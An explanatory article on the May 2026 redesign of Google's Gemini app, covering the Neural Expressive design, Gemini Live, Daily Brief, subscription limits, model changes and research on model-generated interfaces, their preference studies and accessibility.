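# The May 2026 redesign of Google's Gemini app: Neural Expressive, Gemini Live and Daily Brief

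## The Gemini app before May 2026 and what Google announced

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant for the public. Users type or speak a request, with a photo or file if needed, and get back an answer, an image, a draft or other work. The app runs in a web browser and on Android, iOS and macOS. On 19 May 2026, at its annual developer conference, Google I/O, Google released a rebuilt version with a new design called Neural Expressive, in which the model lays out its own answers with pictures, timelines and interactive graphics. Google also moved spoken conversation, which it calls Gemini Live, into the ordinary chat, and offered paying users in the United States Daily Brief, a morning digest of their mail and calendar. Google said in its announcement, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), that more than 900 million people use the app each month.

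Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of models and an app. The models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data and can then produce text, code and images. Google sells other companies access to them and builds them into Search, Gmail and other products. The Gemini app runs on these models and adds a chat window, voices, a stored history of conversations and links to a person's other Google services. Google replaces the models in the app every few months. This makes the redesign harder to judge, since a better answer in September than in May may be due to a new model rather than the design.

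### From Bard to the default assistant on Android

The Gemini app began as Bard, which Google announced on 6 February 2023 in response to ChatGPT, released by OpenAI the previous November. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the US and the UK. It was a web page with a text box and a disclaimer about inaccurate answers, and it ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had shown in 2021 but not released to the public. In May 2023, Google moved Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2, and expanded it to 180 countries. Bard did not reach users in the European Union until July, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked Google to assess its effects on privacy. That September, Google added "extensions", which connected Bard to other Google products and were a forerunner of the connected apps in the present version.

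Google announced the Gemini models in December 2023 and renamed its chatbot after them on 8 February 2024. It released an Android app the same day and put Gemini inside the existing Google app on iPhones. On Android, Gemini replaced Google Assistant, the company's older voice helper, as the default assistant for anyone who installed the new app, though Assistant continued as a separate service. Gemini began replacing Assistant in Android Auto in November 2025 for drivers who had Gemini on their phones, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), a running log of changes to the app. A Mac app followed in April 2026.

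By the spring of 2026, people used the Gemini app both for typed questions, as they had used Bard, and for spoken requests, as they had used Assistant, but the app still kept the two on separate screens.

### Connected apps, Memory and Personal Intelligence

Connected apps are services that a user has allowed Gemini to read or act in. Gemini can search Gmail for a date, a booking or a request that needs a reply, see upcoming events in Google Calendar, and use documents stored in Google Drive. It can also connect to other companies' services. Shortly before the conference, 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Extended’ thinking level, new 3rd-party app integrations* (2026) listed GitHub, OpenStax, Spotify and WhatsApp, and on 19 May Google began to add OpenTable for restaurant bookings, Canva for design and Instacart for groceries. The newer connections are as much for acting as for reading.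 Google's examples were booking a table, ordering the groceries for a recipe and making a flyer.

Memory is the setting that lets Gemini use a person's past chats to shape later answers, so someone who has explained a diet or a project need not explain it again. Google called the feature "past chats" until March 2026, when it began renaming it "memories" and added import tools. Users can ask another company's assistant for a summary of what it has stored about them and paste that into Gemini, or upload a file of old conversations. Gemini may therefore have information about people from before they first used the app.

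Personal Intelligence personalises Gemini using both connected apps and Memory. Google introduced it on 20 January 2026 as a test version for Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US, with connections to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Connecting apps is off by default, and users can turn it on, choose the apps and turn it off again. Google excluded business and education accounts on Workspace, its office suite. It said the aim was to spare people from explaining their circumstances with every request. Daily Brief runs on Personal Intelligence, so it has very little information to use if a subscriber connects no apps.

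### Subscriptions and usage limits

Anyone with a Google account can use the app for free. Google has sold a better version since February 2024, at first under the name Gemini Advanced. In May 2025, Google replaced that plan with Google AI Pro, at $19.99 a month, and added a higher plan, Google AI Ultra (*Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*). The newest and cheapest paid plan is Google AI Plus. According to *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (2026), a guide from the Japanese software vendor Zenken, it launched in Indonesia in September 2025, reached the US in January 2026, and cost $7.99 as of March.

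On the day of the redesign, Google introduced an entry version of Ultra at $99.99 a month. A second version, with the highest limits, cost $200, according to 9to5Google's launch-day report, *Gemini app rolling out ‘Neural Expressive’ redesign, 3.5 Flash, 24/7 Spark agent* (2026). The later prices below come from Google's plan page, *Get more out of Gemini*, as it stood in late November 2026.

| Plan | Monthly price around the May launch | Monthly price in late November 2026 | Usage allowance |
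|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | Standard |
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 (March figure) | $4.99 | 2 times the free allowance |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | $19.99 | 4 times the free allowance |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $200 | $99.99 or $199.99 | 5 or 20 times the Pro allowance |

The subscriptions bundle Gemini with other services. Plus comes with 400 gigabytes of storage, Pro with 5 terabytes and a reduced form of YouTube Premium, and Ultra with at least 20 terabytes and the family version of YouTube Premium. Some subscribers presumably pay for the storage or YouTube Premium and seldom open Gemini.

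The allowances changed just before the redesign. In 2025 Google had published plain daily counts for its stronger model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro: five prompts for free users, 100 for Pro and 500 for Ultra, according to Android Central's *Google breaks down Gemini’s daily limits for prompts and image creation*. From 17 May 2026, as Google explained on a help page, the app instead measured computing work: how complex the prompt is, which features it calls on and how long the chat has become. The allowance refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly ceiling. By these multiples the two versions of Ultra allow 20 and 80 times as much use as a free account, but Google expressed the free allowance itself only as "standard limits", so a user cannot convert any of this into a number of questions. Making images, video or music uses up the allowance faster, as does the Pro model. (For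 users under 18 Google left the old limits alone.)

After users complained, Google loosened some of its usage limits within weeks. heise's *Google loosens usage limits for Gemini models after user feedback* reported that the company had capped how much of the allowance a single prompt could use and had stopped counting failed requests. Prompts to Flash-Lite, the lightest model on offer, no longer counted toward the allowance.

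### What Google announced on 19 May 2026

The table combines Google's announcement with its release notes, which are stricter about who got what.

| Item | Who could get it | Where | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Expressive, the new look | Everyone | Worldwide, on web, Android and iOS | 19 May |
| Answers that the model lays out itself | Everyone, but some forms only in English with the Pro model | Worldwide | 19 May |
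| Gemini Live inside the chat | Everyone | Worldwide, on Android and iOS | 19 May |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, a new model | Everyone | Worldwide | 19 May |
| Gemini Omni, a video model | Adult Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers | Worldwide, with regional differences | 19 May |
| Daily Brief | Adult Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers | United States | 19 May |
| OpenTable, Canva and Instacart connections | Eligible users | OpenTable and Instacart in US English, Canva in English | The weeks after 19 May |
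| Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background | Trusted testers, then adult Ultra subscribers | United States for Ultra | Testers that week, Ultra soon after |
| Dictation and other voice features on the Mac | All users of the Mac app | In English | 29 July |
| Regional dialects for Gemini's voice | Not stated | Not stated | "Soon" |

Everyone on the web, Android and iOS received Neural Expressive, which covers the colours, type, animation and rearranged controls. The release began on 19 May and was gradual, so some phones would have changed later than others.

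The other changes for "everyone" were more uneven than the announcement suggested. Google presented Live inside the chat as part of a redesign for the web, Android and iOS, but its release notes limited that change to the two phone platforms. The two most elaborate kinds of answer, pictures that readers can explore layer by layer and narrated videos of 30 to 60 seconds, appeared only for certain topics, in English, and with the Pro model selected. Someone who wrote to Gemini in Portuguese from a laptop that week would have seen the new look and perhaps a timeline or some pictures among the text, but not Live inside the chat, layered pictures or narrated videos.

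Daily Brief reached far fewer people. It was available only to adults in the US with a paid plan, and they had to opt in. Nearly all the app's users were unable to try it, which limited how much anyone could learn about it in the first months.

Spark, the new dialects and the Mac voice features were not yet available on the day of the announcement. Google added Spark to the Mac app for Ultra subscribers on 30 June, and in late July 9to5Google reported that Pro subscribers had gained access to it the week before. The Mac voice features arrived on 29 July. A user holds down the Fn key and speaks, and Gemini types a tidied version of what they said at the cursor in whatever program is open. Google gave no date for the dialects and had not listed them in its release notes by the end of July.

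Gemini Omni makes and edits short videos from text, pictures and existing footage. Users revise the result by describing the change they want. Gemini Omni launched on the same date as the redesign but otherwise has little in common with it.

### The models behind the app, and the limit on free accounts

At launch the app ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google built for speed and multi-step tasks, and offered the older, slower Gemini 3.1 Pro for harder problems. As of December 2026, it runs mainly on the Gemini 4 series. *Gemini 4 Neon* (Aubard, 2026) describes Hydrogen as the model for quick everyday work, Carbon as the one for long projects that need more reasoning, and Neon as the one in between; Plus subscribers get Hydrogen, Pro subscribers get Hydrogen and Neon, and Ultra subscribers get all three.

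Between those two points, Google removed models from its cheaper plans. In May, free users could select 3.5 Flash or Pro from a menu. Google revised its help page at the start of October, and Moon (2026), in *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9*, reported that free accounts would lose both models and keep only Flash-Lite. Plus subscribers would lose Pro, while Pro and Ultra subscribers would lose nothing, according to Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*. Mehta identified the remaining free model as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although Google had released a 3.5 version in July. Google gave no reason for the cut in its help pages, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. If Google still required the Pro model for layered pictures and narrated videos, as it had in May, free and Plus accounts lost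 those features too.

From 9 October, the menu also had only one entry for free users, "Auto" (Li, 2026, *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*). The same update let users on every plan set how much effort the model puts into an answer. Four days later, Google released Argon, the first Gemini 4 model in the app, to Pro and Ultra subscribers only (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*).

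The restriction to Flash-Lite lasted about five weeks. Google released Hydrogen on 12 November, including to free users, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Free users still cannot choose Hydrogen themselves. Google's system selects a model based on each prompt, so two questions from the same free account may go to different models.

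## Neural Expressive: the new look and controls

Free and paying users all see the same design, though they may get different models. Neural Expressive is a design language, a set of rules for colour, type, shape, motion and touch feedback that makes a product's screens look and behave alike. A designer who adds a button doesn't have to decide its shape or how it moves, and someone who has learned a control on one screen can recognise it on the next. The rules don't determine which controls an app shows first and which it puts in a menu. Reviewers of the new Gemini app mostly liked the look but objected to those choices.

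### What moved

The table shows the main changes on Android, based on 9to5Google's launch-day coverage and Android Authority's *Android users are finally starting to see Google's major Gemini app design* (2026).

| Part of the app | Before May 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Home screen | White and grey, with a greeting and suggested requests | Blue-and-white gradient, with a larger greeting and no suggestions |
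| Buttons at the text box | Attachments, tools, models, dictation and Live, below the box | A plus sign, dictation and Live, inside a pill-shaped box |
| Attachments and tools | Two menus | One menu, behind the plus sign |
| Model picker | Below the text box | Top left |
| Account and settings | Top right of the home screen | Bottom of the side panel |

The emptier home screen leaves more room for typing and talking. The text box floats above the keyboard, and starting a spoken conversation no longer takes the user to a separate screen. But the old suggestions showed new users that the app could also make pictures, video and music. Android Authority's *I tried Gemini's redesigned Android app. Here's what Google got wrong* (2026) describes the suggestions as ugly but counts this in their favour. New users now have to open a menu to find this out.

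That long menu has Photos, Camera and the user's recent images at the top, with files, Google Drive documents and notebooks further along. The tools are below them: Guided learning, Deep research, Canvas (a workspace for documents and code), buttons for creating music, video and images, and a switch for Personal Intelligence. Jenny Blackburn, who leads the design of Gemini's interface, explained the reasoning in Fast Company Middle East's *Google redesigns Gemini AI*. She said people often use the phone's camera to show Gemini what they mean, and had asked for an easier way to switch between typing, speaking and uploading. The menu suits someone who wants to attach a photo, but anyone looking for Deep research has to look under a symbol that means "attach a file" in most apps.

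Android Authority's *Gemini's new app design makes me worried for the future of Android* reports that a month after the release, its writer still hesitated every time between the Photos and Create image icons. Photos adds a picture to a request, while Create image changes what Gemini will do with the request. This complaint carries more weight than those from launch week because the writer had had time to get used to the menu.

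On phones, the model picker was at the top of the screen until Google moved it beside the text box during the Gemini 2.5 period (9to5Google's *Gemini redesign moves model switcher into the prompt bar*). By March 2026 Google was testing a return to the top, according to Android Authority's *A cleaner, unified Gemini interface could be coming to your Android phone* (2026), and in May it made the change for everyone. At first, only a small unlabelled arrow marked the picker. Within four days Google had added the current model's name next to the arrow, a change Android Authority's reviewer welcomed.

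### The side panel, Gems and accounts

The side panel now fills a phone's whole screen and lists New chat, Search chats, Library, Gems, Notebooks and recent conversations. Library, formerly called "My stuff", holds what the user has made with Gemini. Some users also saw separate entries for images and videos.

Gems are versions of Gemini set up for a particular job, such as Google's ready-made Gem that suggests meals from leftovers. An earlier side panel showed the user's two most recent Gems and a link to the others, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolls out search and nav drawer redesign, direct copying*. The May version had only a general entry for Gems, so people who used the same Gem every day needed an extra step to open it.

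The account switcher's new location drew the angriest reaction. In most of Google's Android apps, users can switch accounts by swiping across the profile picture at the top right. In the redesigned Gemini app, they had to open the side panel and swipe there. The app then refreshed and closed the panel, so they had to open it again to switch back. Android Authority's writer, who uses personal, work and family accounts, wrote "I hate it." People with one account would hardly have noticed the change.

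### Colour, type, motion and touch

While Gemini prepares an answer, the top half of the app glows and cycles through the colours of the Gemini icon. The old app showed a small spinning icon instead. Blackburn said her team wanted "to create the feeling of seeing neurons fire", and that the movement referred to the model processing data.

Google's designers explained their use of gradients in January 2026, in a post covered by 9to5Google's *Google equates Gemini's gradient design to 1984's smiling Macintosh* (2026). They compared their task with that of Susan Kare, whose icons for the first Macintosh, such as the trash can and paintbrush, made unfamiliar computer operations easy to grasp. AI has no such obvious object, so the designers chose gradients, which they said could direct attention and "make the system feel alive". They also argued that motion makes Gemini's processing feel more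 transparent. The comparison with Kare seems weak on this point, because people can tell from a trash can icon what will happen to a file, but a moving glow shows them only that Gemini is busy, not what it is doing or whether the answer will be right.

The lettering is noticeably thinner. Android Authority's writer identified it as Roboto Flex, a version of Android's usual typeface with adjustable stroke thickness. Google uses heavier strokes for the important parts of an answer and lighter ones elsewhere, which should help people who skim. The same writer found the ordinary text too thin and somewhat harder to read than before.

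Google listed haptic feedback (small vibrations from the phone) among the new features but did not say which actions trigger it. Android Authority called the haptics slightly improved. The iPhone app gained a translucent effect that resembles Apple's Liquid Glass design language, but the Android app did not have it.

### Material 3 Expressive and its user research

Material Design is Google's system of rules and ready-made components for Android apps. Its 2025 version, Material 3 Expressive, uses bolder colour, shape, size and motion to draw attention to important controls and give screens more feeling.

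Neural Expressive is related to Material 3 Expressive, though Google has been vague about how. In *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Google introduced Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features for its most advanced Android devices, and said that their design language "builds upon Material 3 Expressive". Android Authority reported that Gemini Intelligence uses the same new design as the Gemini app. Before the redesign, Gemini's home screen already had a shape-shifting animation based on Material 3 Expressive shapes.

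Google's *Better, Easier, Emotional UX* describes 46 studies that the company's researchers ran for the older system over three years, with hundreds of designs and more than 18,000 participants. They used surveys, focus groups, experiments, usability tests and eye tracking. On balance, every age group preferred the expressive designs, and 87% of people aged 18 to 24 did. Participants also rated the designs 34% higher for modernity and 30% higher for "rebelliousness", Google's term for a brand seeming bold and willing to break with convention.

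Those are measures of taste. The main evidence for ease of use is a laboratory test in which people wearing eye-tracking glasses used ten apps in both ordinary Material 3 and expressive versions, in random order. They spotted important controls up to four times faster in the expressive versions. In the email app, for example, the researchers asked participants to send a message. The ordinary version had a small Send button among other controls in the top toolbar. The expressive version had a larger button in a different colour just above the keyboard, and participants spotted it four times faster. With the expressive designs, participants aged 45 and over, who usually take longer to find things on a screen, did about as well as younger ones.

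The result is less firm than the size of the whole programme suggests, because Google did not report how many of the 18,000 people took part in the eye-tracking test. "Up to four times" is also the best result rather than the average, and Google was testing its own product. Still, it is plausible that people find a large coloured button near their thumb sooner than a small one in a toolbar.

These results are harder to apply to a chat app. Participants in the email test knew what they wanted to do and had to find the button for it. Few people have trouble finding the text box in Gemini. They are more likely to have trouble knowing what the app can do, wording a request or judging the reply, and none of the tasks Google described tested these things. The results apply most clearly to the dictation and Live buttons, which are probably easier to spot now that there are fewer controls around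 them. Google moved the tools and the account switcher from the main screen into a menu or panel, which is roughly the reverse of what had worked in the email app.

Some of Google's less successful experiments seem more relevant. When the researchers removed the text labels from actions in an email app, people found it harder to use. When they replaced a playlist's vertical list with scattered album covers, participants thought it looked modern and exciting but found it harder to use. Google concluded that designers should respect established patterns. A year later, it released the redesigned Gemini app with an unlabelled model picker and an account switcher in an unusual place. The researchers also found that larger buttons and strong contrast helped people with visual or movement impairments, which does not support thinner lettering.

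Google has published no comparable user study of Neural Expressive itself. Blackburn said her team drew on user data and feedback, but the "rigorous testing" she described checked that the new kinds of answer did not take longer to appear. She also said every change was meant to make answers easier to scan and less tiring to read, but Google has not released measurements that show whether the changes achieved this.

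### Reception and Google's revisions

Android Authority's reviewer had the old and new apps side by side on different phones and thought the new one looked better "by a mile", but kept wanting to go back to the old one because the tidy home screen had moved the clutter into menus without reducing it. The site's later article praised the colours, the animations and a more responsive microphone, but made much the same criticism of the controls. Both articles were positive about the new Gemini Live. Snyder (2026) also liked it, and preferred it to the main chat, in *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*.

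Design writers were kinder. urdesignmag admired the motion, writing that "Gemini now breathes" where other AI tools freeze or show a spinning symbol. Fast Company Middle East, drawing largely on the interview with Blackburn, suggested the redesign might set a new standard for AI products. Dezeen's *Google rolls out Neural Expressive redesign of Gemini AI tool* mostly reported the keynote by Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of Gemini, who said "good design is about how it works".

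None of this shows what ordinary users think. People who write about Android know the old layout well, and they are probably more likely than most users to switch between several accounts. Google's own research found that unfamiliarity made expressive designs less successful, so some of the early irritation may have worn off. I trust the complaints that Google later acted on more, since the company can see how people use the app.

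 It acted on several of them over the following months.

The first concerned the overlay, the floating bar that opens on top of other apps when someone calls up Gemini on an Android phone. Its initial Neural Expressive version lacked the tools, so users had to open the full app to reach them. In June, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google had put them back. This moved the row of upload buttons higher on the screen, where it is slightly harder to reach with one hand.

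Google took longer to reorganize the settings, which it had divided between the account menu and a separate settings page. Schenck (2026) called this arrangement "weirdly spread out" in *Gemini's big UI cleanup gets ready for a settings overhaul*. In October Google merged the settings into a single page with account management and usage limits at the top, as the Japanese technology site HelenTech showed in *Android 版 Gemini アプリ、サイドパネルと設定画面が刷新。設定項目が 1 ページにまとまる*. The same update moved search to the top right of the side panel and Library to second place in the list. By 6 November the account switcher was also available again at the top right of the home screen, Rao (2026) reported in *Google is quietly reworking Gemini's sidebar and testing a new overlay animation*.

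Gems fared worse in the October side panel, which shows five entries and keeps the rest behind a "More" button. HelenTech listed Gems eighth. It mentioned no change to the plus menu, the other main source of complaints.

### The spread of the look since May

Google dates the release to 19 May, but iPhone users began seeing the new design early that month, and some Android users got it on 18 May. The Mac app followed in July, with the same gradient around the text box and thin outlined icons (Li (2026), in *Gemini for macOS gets Neural Expressive, AI Mode on Android redesigned*). The Gemini panel in Chrome still had the old design at that point.

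Around the start of August, Google replaced the Android overlay's floating card with a full-screen frosted-glass effect, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Gemini's new blurred UI is finally reaching Android phones*. Google was already testing a more animated version, which Android Authority's *Gemini's glowy makeover appears headed for the floating overlay and Live screens* (2026) described as having blurred edges, drifting coloured dots and a deliberately slow opening animation.

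Google released that version first on its own Pixel 11 phones, then extended it to all Android phones in late October through an update to the Google app. In *Google is giving Gemini's overlay a literal sparkle on your Android phone*, Gangwar (2026) noted that the text box also gained shaded edges, which are easy to see in dark mode and almost invisible in light mode. The update did not move the overlay's controls.

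Google was also testing a matching look for Gemini Live that month, with a round button in place of the pill (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's working on a new look for Gemini Live*). In early November, Rao found two more experiments in an unreleased version of the app. One further lengthened the overlay's opening animation. The other moved the New chat button from the top of the side panel to the bottom right, within thumb's reach.

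## Answers that the model lays out itself

Neural Expressive sets the look of the buttons and menus around an answer, but the May 2026 release also changed the answers themselves. Gemini had mostly replied in text, sometimes with a table or a static diagram. Google announced that Gemini "now designs tailored responses in real time" instead of producing a wall of text. According to 9to5Google, the most important information comes first in bold, followed by images, timelines, narrated videos and interactive graphics where relevant. Researchers call this generative UI (user interface), in which the model generates a layout for each particular question.

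Chatbots have put key phrases in bold for years using Markdown, a code of asterisks and other symbols that an app turns into bold type, headings and lists. A timeline is harder to produce because the model has to supply dates and events in a form the app can place along a line. An interactive graphic is also harder because it is a small working program. Google said in its release notes that Gemini considers the best way to organise the information for every prompt, so it can still answer a simple question in a sentence.

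### How a model builds such an answer

Google has not explained how the May version works. The best public guide is a research system that Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025), in *Generative UI*, a Google Research blog post, identified as the basis of an earlier experiment in the app called dynamic view. The accompanying paper, *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), includes about 3,000 words of instructions that an early prototype gave to the model. One example in them is a visitor to Singapore who names a hotel and asks for a sightseeing run of up to 10 kilometres. The prototype would handle the request roughly like this:

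1. The model interprets the request. The route has to start and end at the hotel, pass some sights and stay under 10 kilometres.
2. It chooses a form, in this case a map with one to three routes the visitor can select.
3. It searches the web for the hotel's coordinates and the nearby sights. The instructions made searching compulsory for named people and places and for anything that might have changed recently.
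4. It lists about a dozen possible features, such as the current weather, and drops those that are weak or that it cannot verify.
5. It writes a complete web page, including the code that makes the map work. For each picture it writes an address that tells Google's server either to find an existing image or to generate one.
6. Small repair programs go over the page. They insert the key that Google Maps requires, fix common coding errors and deal with icons that the model has invented.
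7. The visitor's browser draws the page, fetches the pictures and reports any errors.

Since the result is a program, it also needs limits. The prototype's instructions forbade the page to access the window around it or store data in the browser. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* describes a similar precaution for components from outside services, which run in isolated frames. It also lists "UI injection", which is related to prompt injection, among the risks developers must address.

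The prototype used interaction more than most readers would want. Its instructions required the model to build an application even when text would be enough, so someone who asked for the time would get a working clock.

### Fixed templates and interfaces written afresh

A company can also have its developers build a library of parts, such as a timeline, a photo carousel and a comparison table, and let the model choose among them and fill them in. The model writes only a short structured description, and the app draws the interface from it. Leviathan and colleagues call this "Templated UI". Developers can test each part once, and the model cannot easily break it, but readers get only the parts in the library. A model that writes the interface from scratch can produce a game or a physics simulation that no developer planned, but nobody has tested that program before the reader opens it.

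Many developers expect templates to be faster and more reliable as well. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (Huang, 2026) tested this with 20 requests for animated explanations of subjects such as the pendulum, binary search and the Monty Hall problem. Three Claude models and a smaller open model, Qwen3-14B, answered each request both as a complete web page and as a compact description for a fixed player program. The descriptions were 25–48% shorter, but with reasoning switched on, no model finished significantly faster. The Claude models reasoned far more before writing the descriptions, and Qwen reasoned so long in both formats that a shorter answer saved little time. After one chance to repair errors, 95–100% of the web pages worked, but only 33% of Qwen's descriptions did.

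This is weaker evidence against templates than it looks, because Huang's format appeared only in the models' prompt. A company can train a model on its own library, and Huang cites work in which a small model, after such training, came close to the quality of a much larger one.

Google has disclosed the method for dynamic view, which wrote its interfaces afresh, but not the method for the answers it introduced in May 2026. PPC Land inferred that the app's interactive simulations, which arrived in April, are generated code, "most likely JavaScript", but in October Huang noted that their format was still not publicly documented. Blackburn's remark that the new kinds of answer took no longer to appear is an indirect clue. Google's research system often needed a minute or two to write a page, so ordinary answers in the app probably rely on ready-made parts, with fresh code only for some interactive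 graphics. OpenAI has since released a rival feature, Intelligent UI, with GPT-6 in ChatGPT. By Huang's reading of the announcement, it uses structured descriptions.

### From the November 2025 experiments to the main chat

Google first offered generated layouts in the app on 18 November 2025, as two experiments. Visual layout produced a magazine-style page with photos and modules where users could enter their preferences. *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, from Google, gives the example of a three-day trip to Rome, presented as an itinerary the user could explore and adjust. Dynamic view coded a new interface for each prompt, such as a Van Gogh gallery with the story of his life beside each painting.

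Visual layout used existing images from approved websites, sometimes with a link to the source, while dynamic view could generate its own images, which counted toward the user's daily image limit. On a computer, users chose either one from the Tools menu, though some accounts had only one. The mobile app did not offer dynamic view, according to Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*.

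Android Authority's *Gemini's Dynamic View is great, just don't use it for every prompt* (2025) praised dynamic view for planning and learning, but found that for some other prompts it took too long and offered nothing more than a text answer. In an Android Authority reader poll, 12% of respondents had tried it. One reader called it a game changer for learning, while another called it "a glorified webpage" and preferred visual layout.

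Google added interactive simulations to ordinary Gemini chats on 9 April 2026 (*The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models*, 2026). The May release made layouts part of Gemini's normal answers. Android Authority had advised users to know when to use dynamic view and when to avoid it, but Gemini now makes that choice for them.

### Google's study of generative UI

Google's main evidence that people like generated layouts comes from the same research paper, first published in November 2025. Leviathan and colleagues used two sets of prompts. They drew 100 at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight as nonsensical or sensitive. They also chose 100 requests for information themselves. For each prompt they compared five formats: a generated page, a Markdown answer, plain text, the top Google Search result, and a web page made by a human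 expert. The experts were 18 freelancers who spent about three to five hours on each page and earned $100 to $130 for it.

Raters saw two formats side by side and chose one or neither. Two raters judged each result. The table gives the percentage who preferred each format, and the rest were neutral.

| Generated page compared with | LMArena: preferred generated page | LMArena: preferred the other | Information requests: preferred generated page | Information requests: preferred the other |
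|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's page | 35.3% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 55.5% |
| Markdown answer | 82.8% | 13.9% | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% | 6.7% | 73.5% | 19.0% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 3.5% |

The preference for generated pages over Markdown is too large to dismiss, but the study was narrow. Raters saw finished pages that the researchers had loaded in advance, so nobody had to wait. The study measured which result they preferred, not whether they learned more or noticed mistakes. The raters also had not asked the questions themselves, and someone who wants a fact in a hurry may be less patient with an attractive page than a paid rater. Generated pages beat Markdown by a wider margin on the researchers' own prompts, which favoured visual answers. These prompts included "Cute monster gallery", "Visual history of Chemistry" and a request for a maze generator.

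The choice of model mattered much more than the long instructions. On the LMArena prompts, 29% of pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 60% from the lighter 2.0 Flash-Lite had errors in the output. The team recorded none with Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3, though it warned that coding errors still occur occasionally. On the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, raters' choices put pages made with the full instructions 57 points above pages made with minimal ones. By the usual formula, that means winning about 58% of comparisons. The gap between Gemini 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash was 374 points, or about 90% of comparisons. Results for one Gemini model are therefore a poor guide to what a user on a different plan will get.

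### Other studies of preference, tasks and learning

Researchers outside Google have also found that people prefer generated interfaces. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech, reported a 72% improvement in human preference over chat in the best case.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a study from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research, examined practical tasks such as changing a flight. Reviewers compared text with generated forms on 100 tasks. The forms cut the average exchange from 3.4 rounds to 1.2, because a user could set the date, cabin and seat together instead of answering one question after another. However, the comparison included only tasks whose forms had already worked in all three trials. In the wider benchmark, which used simulated users, 52% of failures came from unsuccessful interaction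 with the form. One form let the user select only one item when the task required several. Another had a fixed cabin class and submitted the wrong one, although the user had stated the right one.

The evidence on learning is thin. *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026) had eight people study mathematical proofs with interactive and non-interactive chatbot answers. They clearly preferred the interactive version and felt more involved. Their quiz scores averaged 80.0% with it and 77.5% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful with eight people. The result at least suggests that people can prefer one kind of answer without learning more from it.

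### One question answered both ways

Google's example for the April simulations was the Moon's orbit. Suppose a student asks Gemini why the Moon doesn't fall to Earth. A good text answer might read:

The Moon is always falling toward the Earth, but it moves sideways fast enough, at about 1 kilometre per second, to keep missing it. If it were much slower, it would swing closer to the Earth or even hit it. At about 1.4 kilometres per second, it would escape.

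That takes perhaps 15 seconds to read. A student who wants the mathematics could ask for it and get the formula for the speed of a circular orbit, v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and r the distance between the two centres.

The generated layout could open with the same bold sentence and add an animation of the Earth and Moon, with sliders for the Moon's starting speed and the strength of gravity. If the student lowers the speed, the circular orbit becomes an oval and eventually meets the Earth. If they raise it far enough, the Moon escapes. With gravity twice as strong, the Moon needs about 1.4 times the speed to stay in a circle. The formula implies this too, but many students would not see it there. With the sliders, they can guess what will happen and then test the guess, which they can't do with text.

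Text is quicker for students to read than a simulation and easier to copy into notes, and they can check "1 kilometre per second" in any encyclopedia. But a simulation's behaviour depends on code that few students will read. The program has to calculate the orbit in small steps, and the simplest method moves the Moon in a straight line during each step. Every step then ends slightly too far from the Earth, so the Moon gradually drifts away even at the correct speed. A student could reasonably conclude from a smooth, convincing graphic that the Moon's orbit is unstable.

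For other questions, a layout doesn't help. One prompt in Google's study was "is 897 prime?" A page of sliders would only delay the answer, which is no, because 897 is 3 × 13 × 23.

### Delay and computing cost

Google's researchers named speed as a main limitation. They said they cut the wait by about half by showing the page while the model was still writing it. That still leaves a wait of 30 seconds or more for many pages. In *When Interfaces Speak*, most reviewers found the delay acceptable on 85% of the tasks, but those were bookings and similar jobs, where the form replaced several rounds of typing. People are likely to accept less delay for a quick factual question.

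Users' allowances now depend on how much computing their requests take, so an elaborate layout should use up more of an allowance than a paragraph does. Google has not said how much more, and a layout may use up part of a user's allowance even if the user did not ask for one.

### Accessibility for screen readers

Blind people often use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud or sends its contents to a braille display. Screen readers handle plain text answers well, but for buttons, sliders and charts they depend on labels in the code that sighted users never see. A model that generates a new interface for each answer has to write these labels correctly every time.

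So far, models do not reliably produce accessible pages. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents make 90 websites: course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals with charts. None was fully accessible. All 90 had text with too little contrast, and 25 of the 30 travel journals had faults in their charts, such as missing labels. Three blind testers then tried some of the sites, and each reported between five and ten problems on one meal planner. Sighted users might have noticed little wrong, since 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test.

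The study did not include Gemini, and its websites were larger than a typical chat answer, but the agents' habits seem likely to carry over to Gemini's answers. Nearly half of the agents whose reasoning the researchers could read mentioned accessibility, but none ran a check for it. Adding general accessibility instructions raised the average score on a matched set of 24 sites from 88 to 92 out of 100, but lowered the score for working functions by 19 points.

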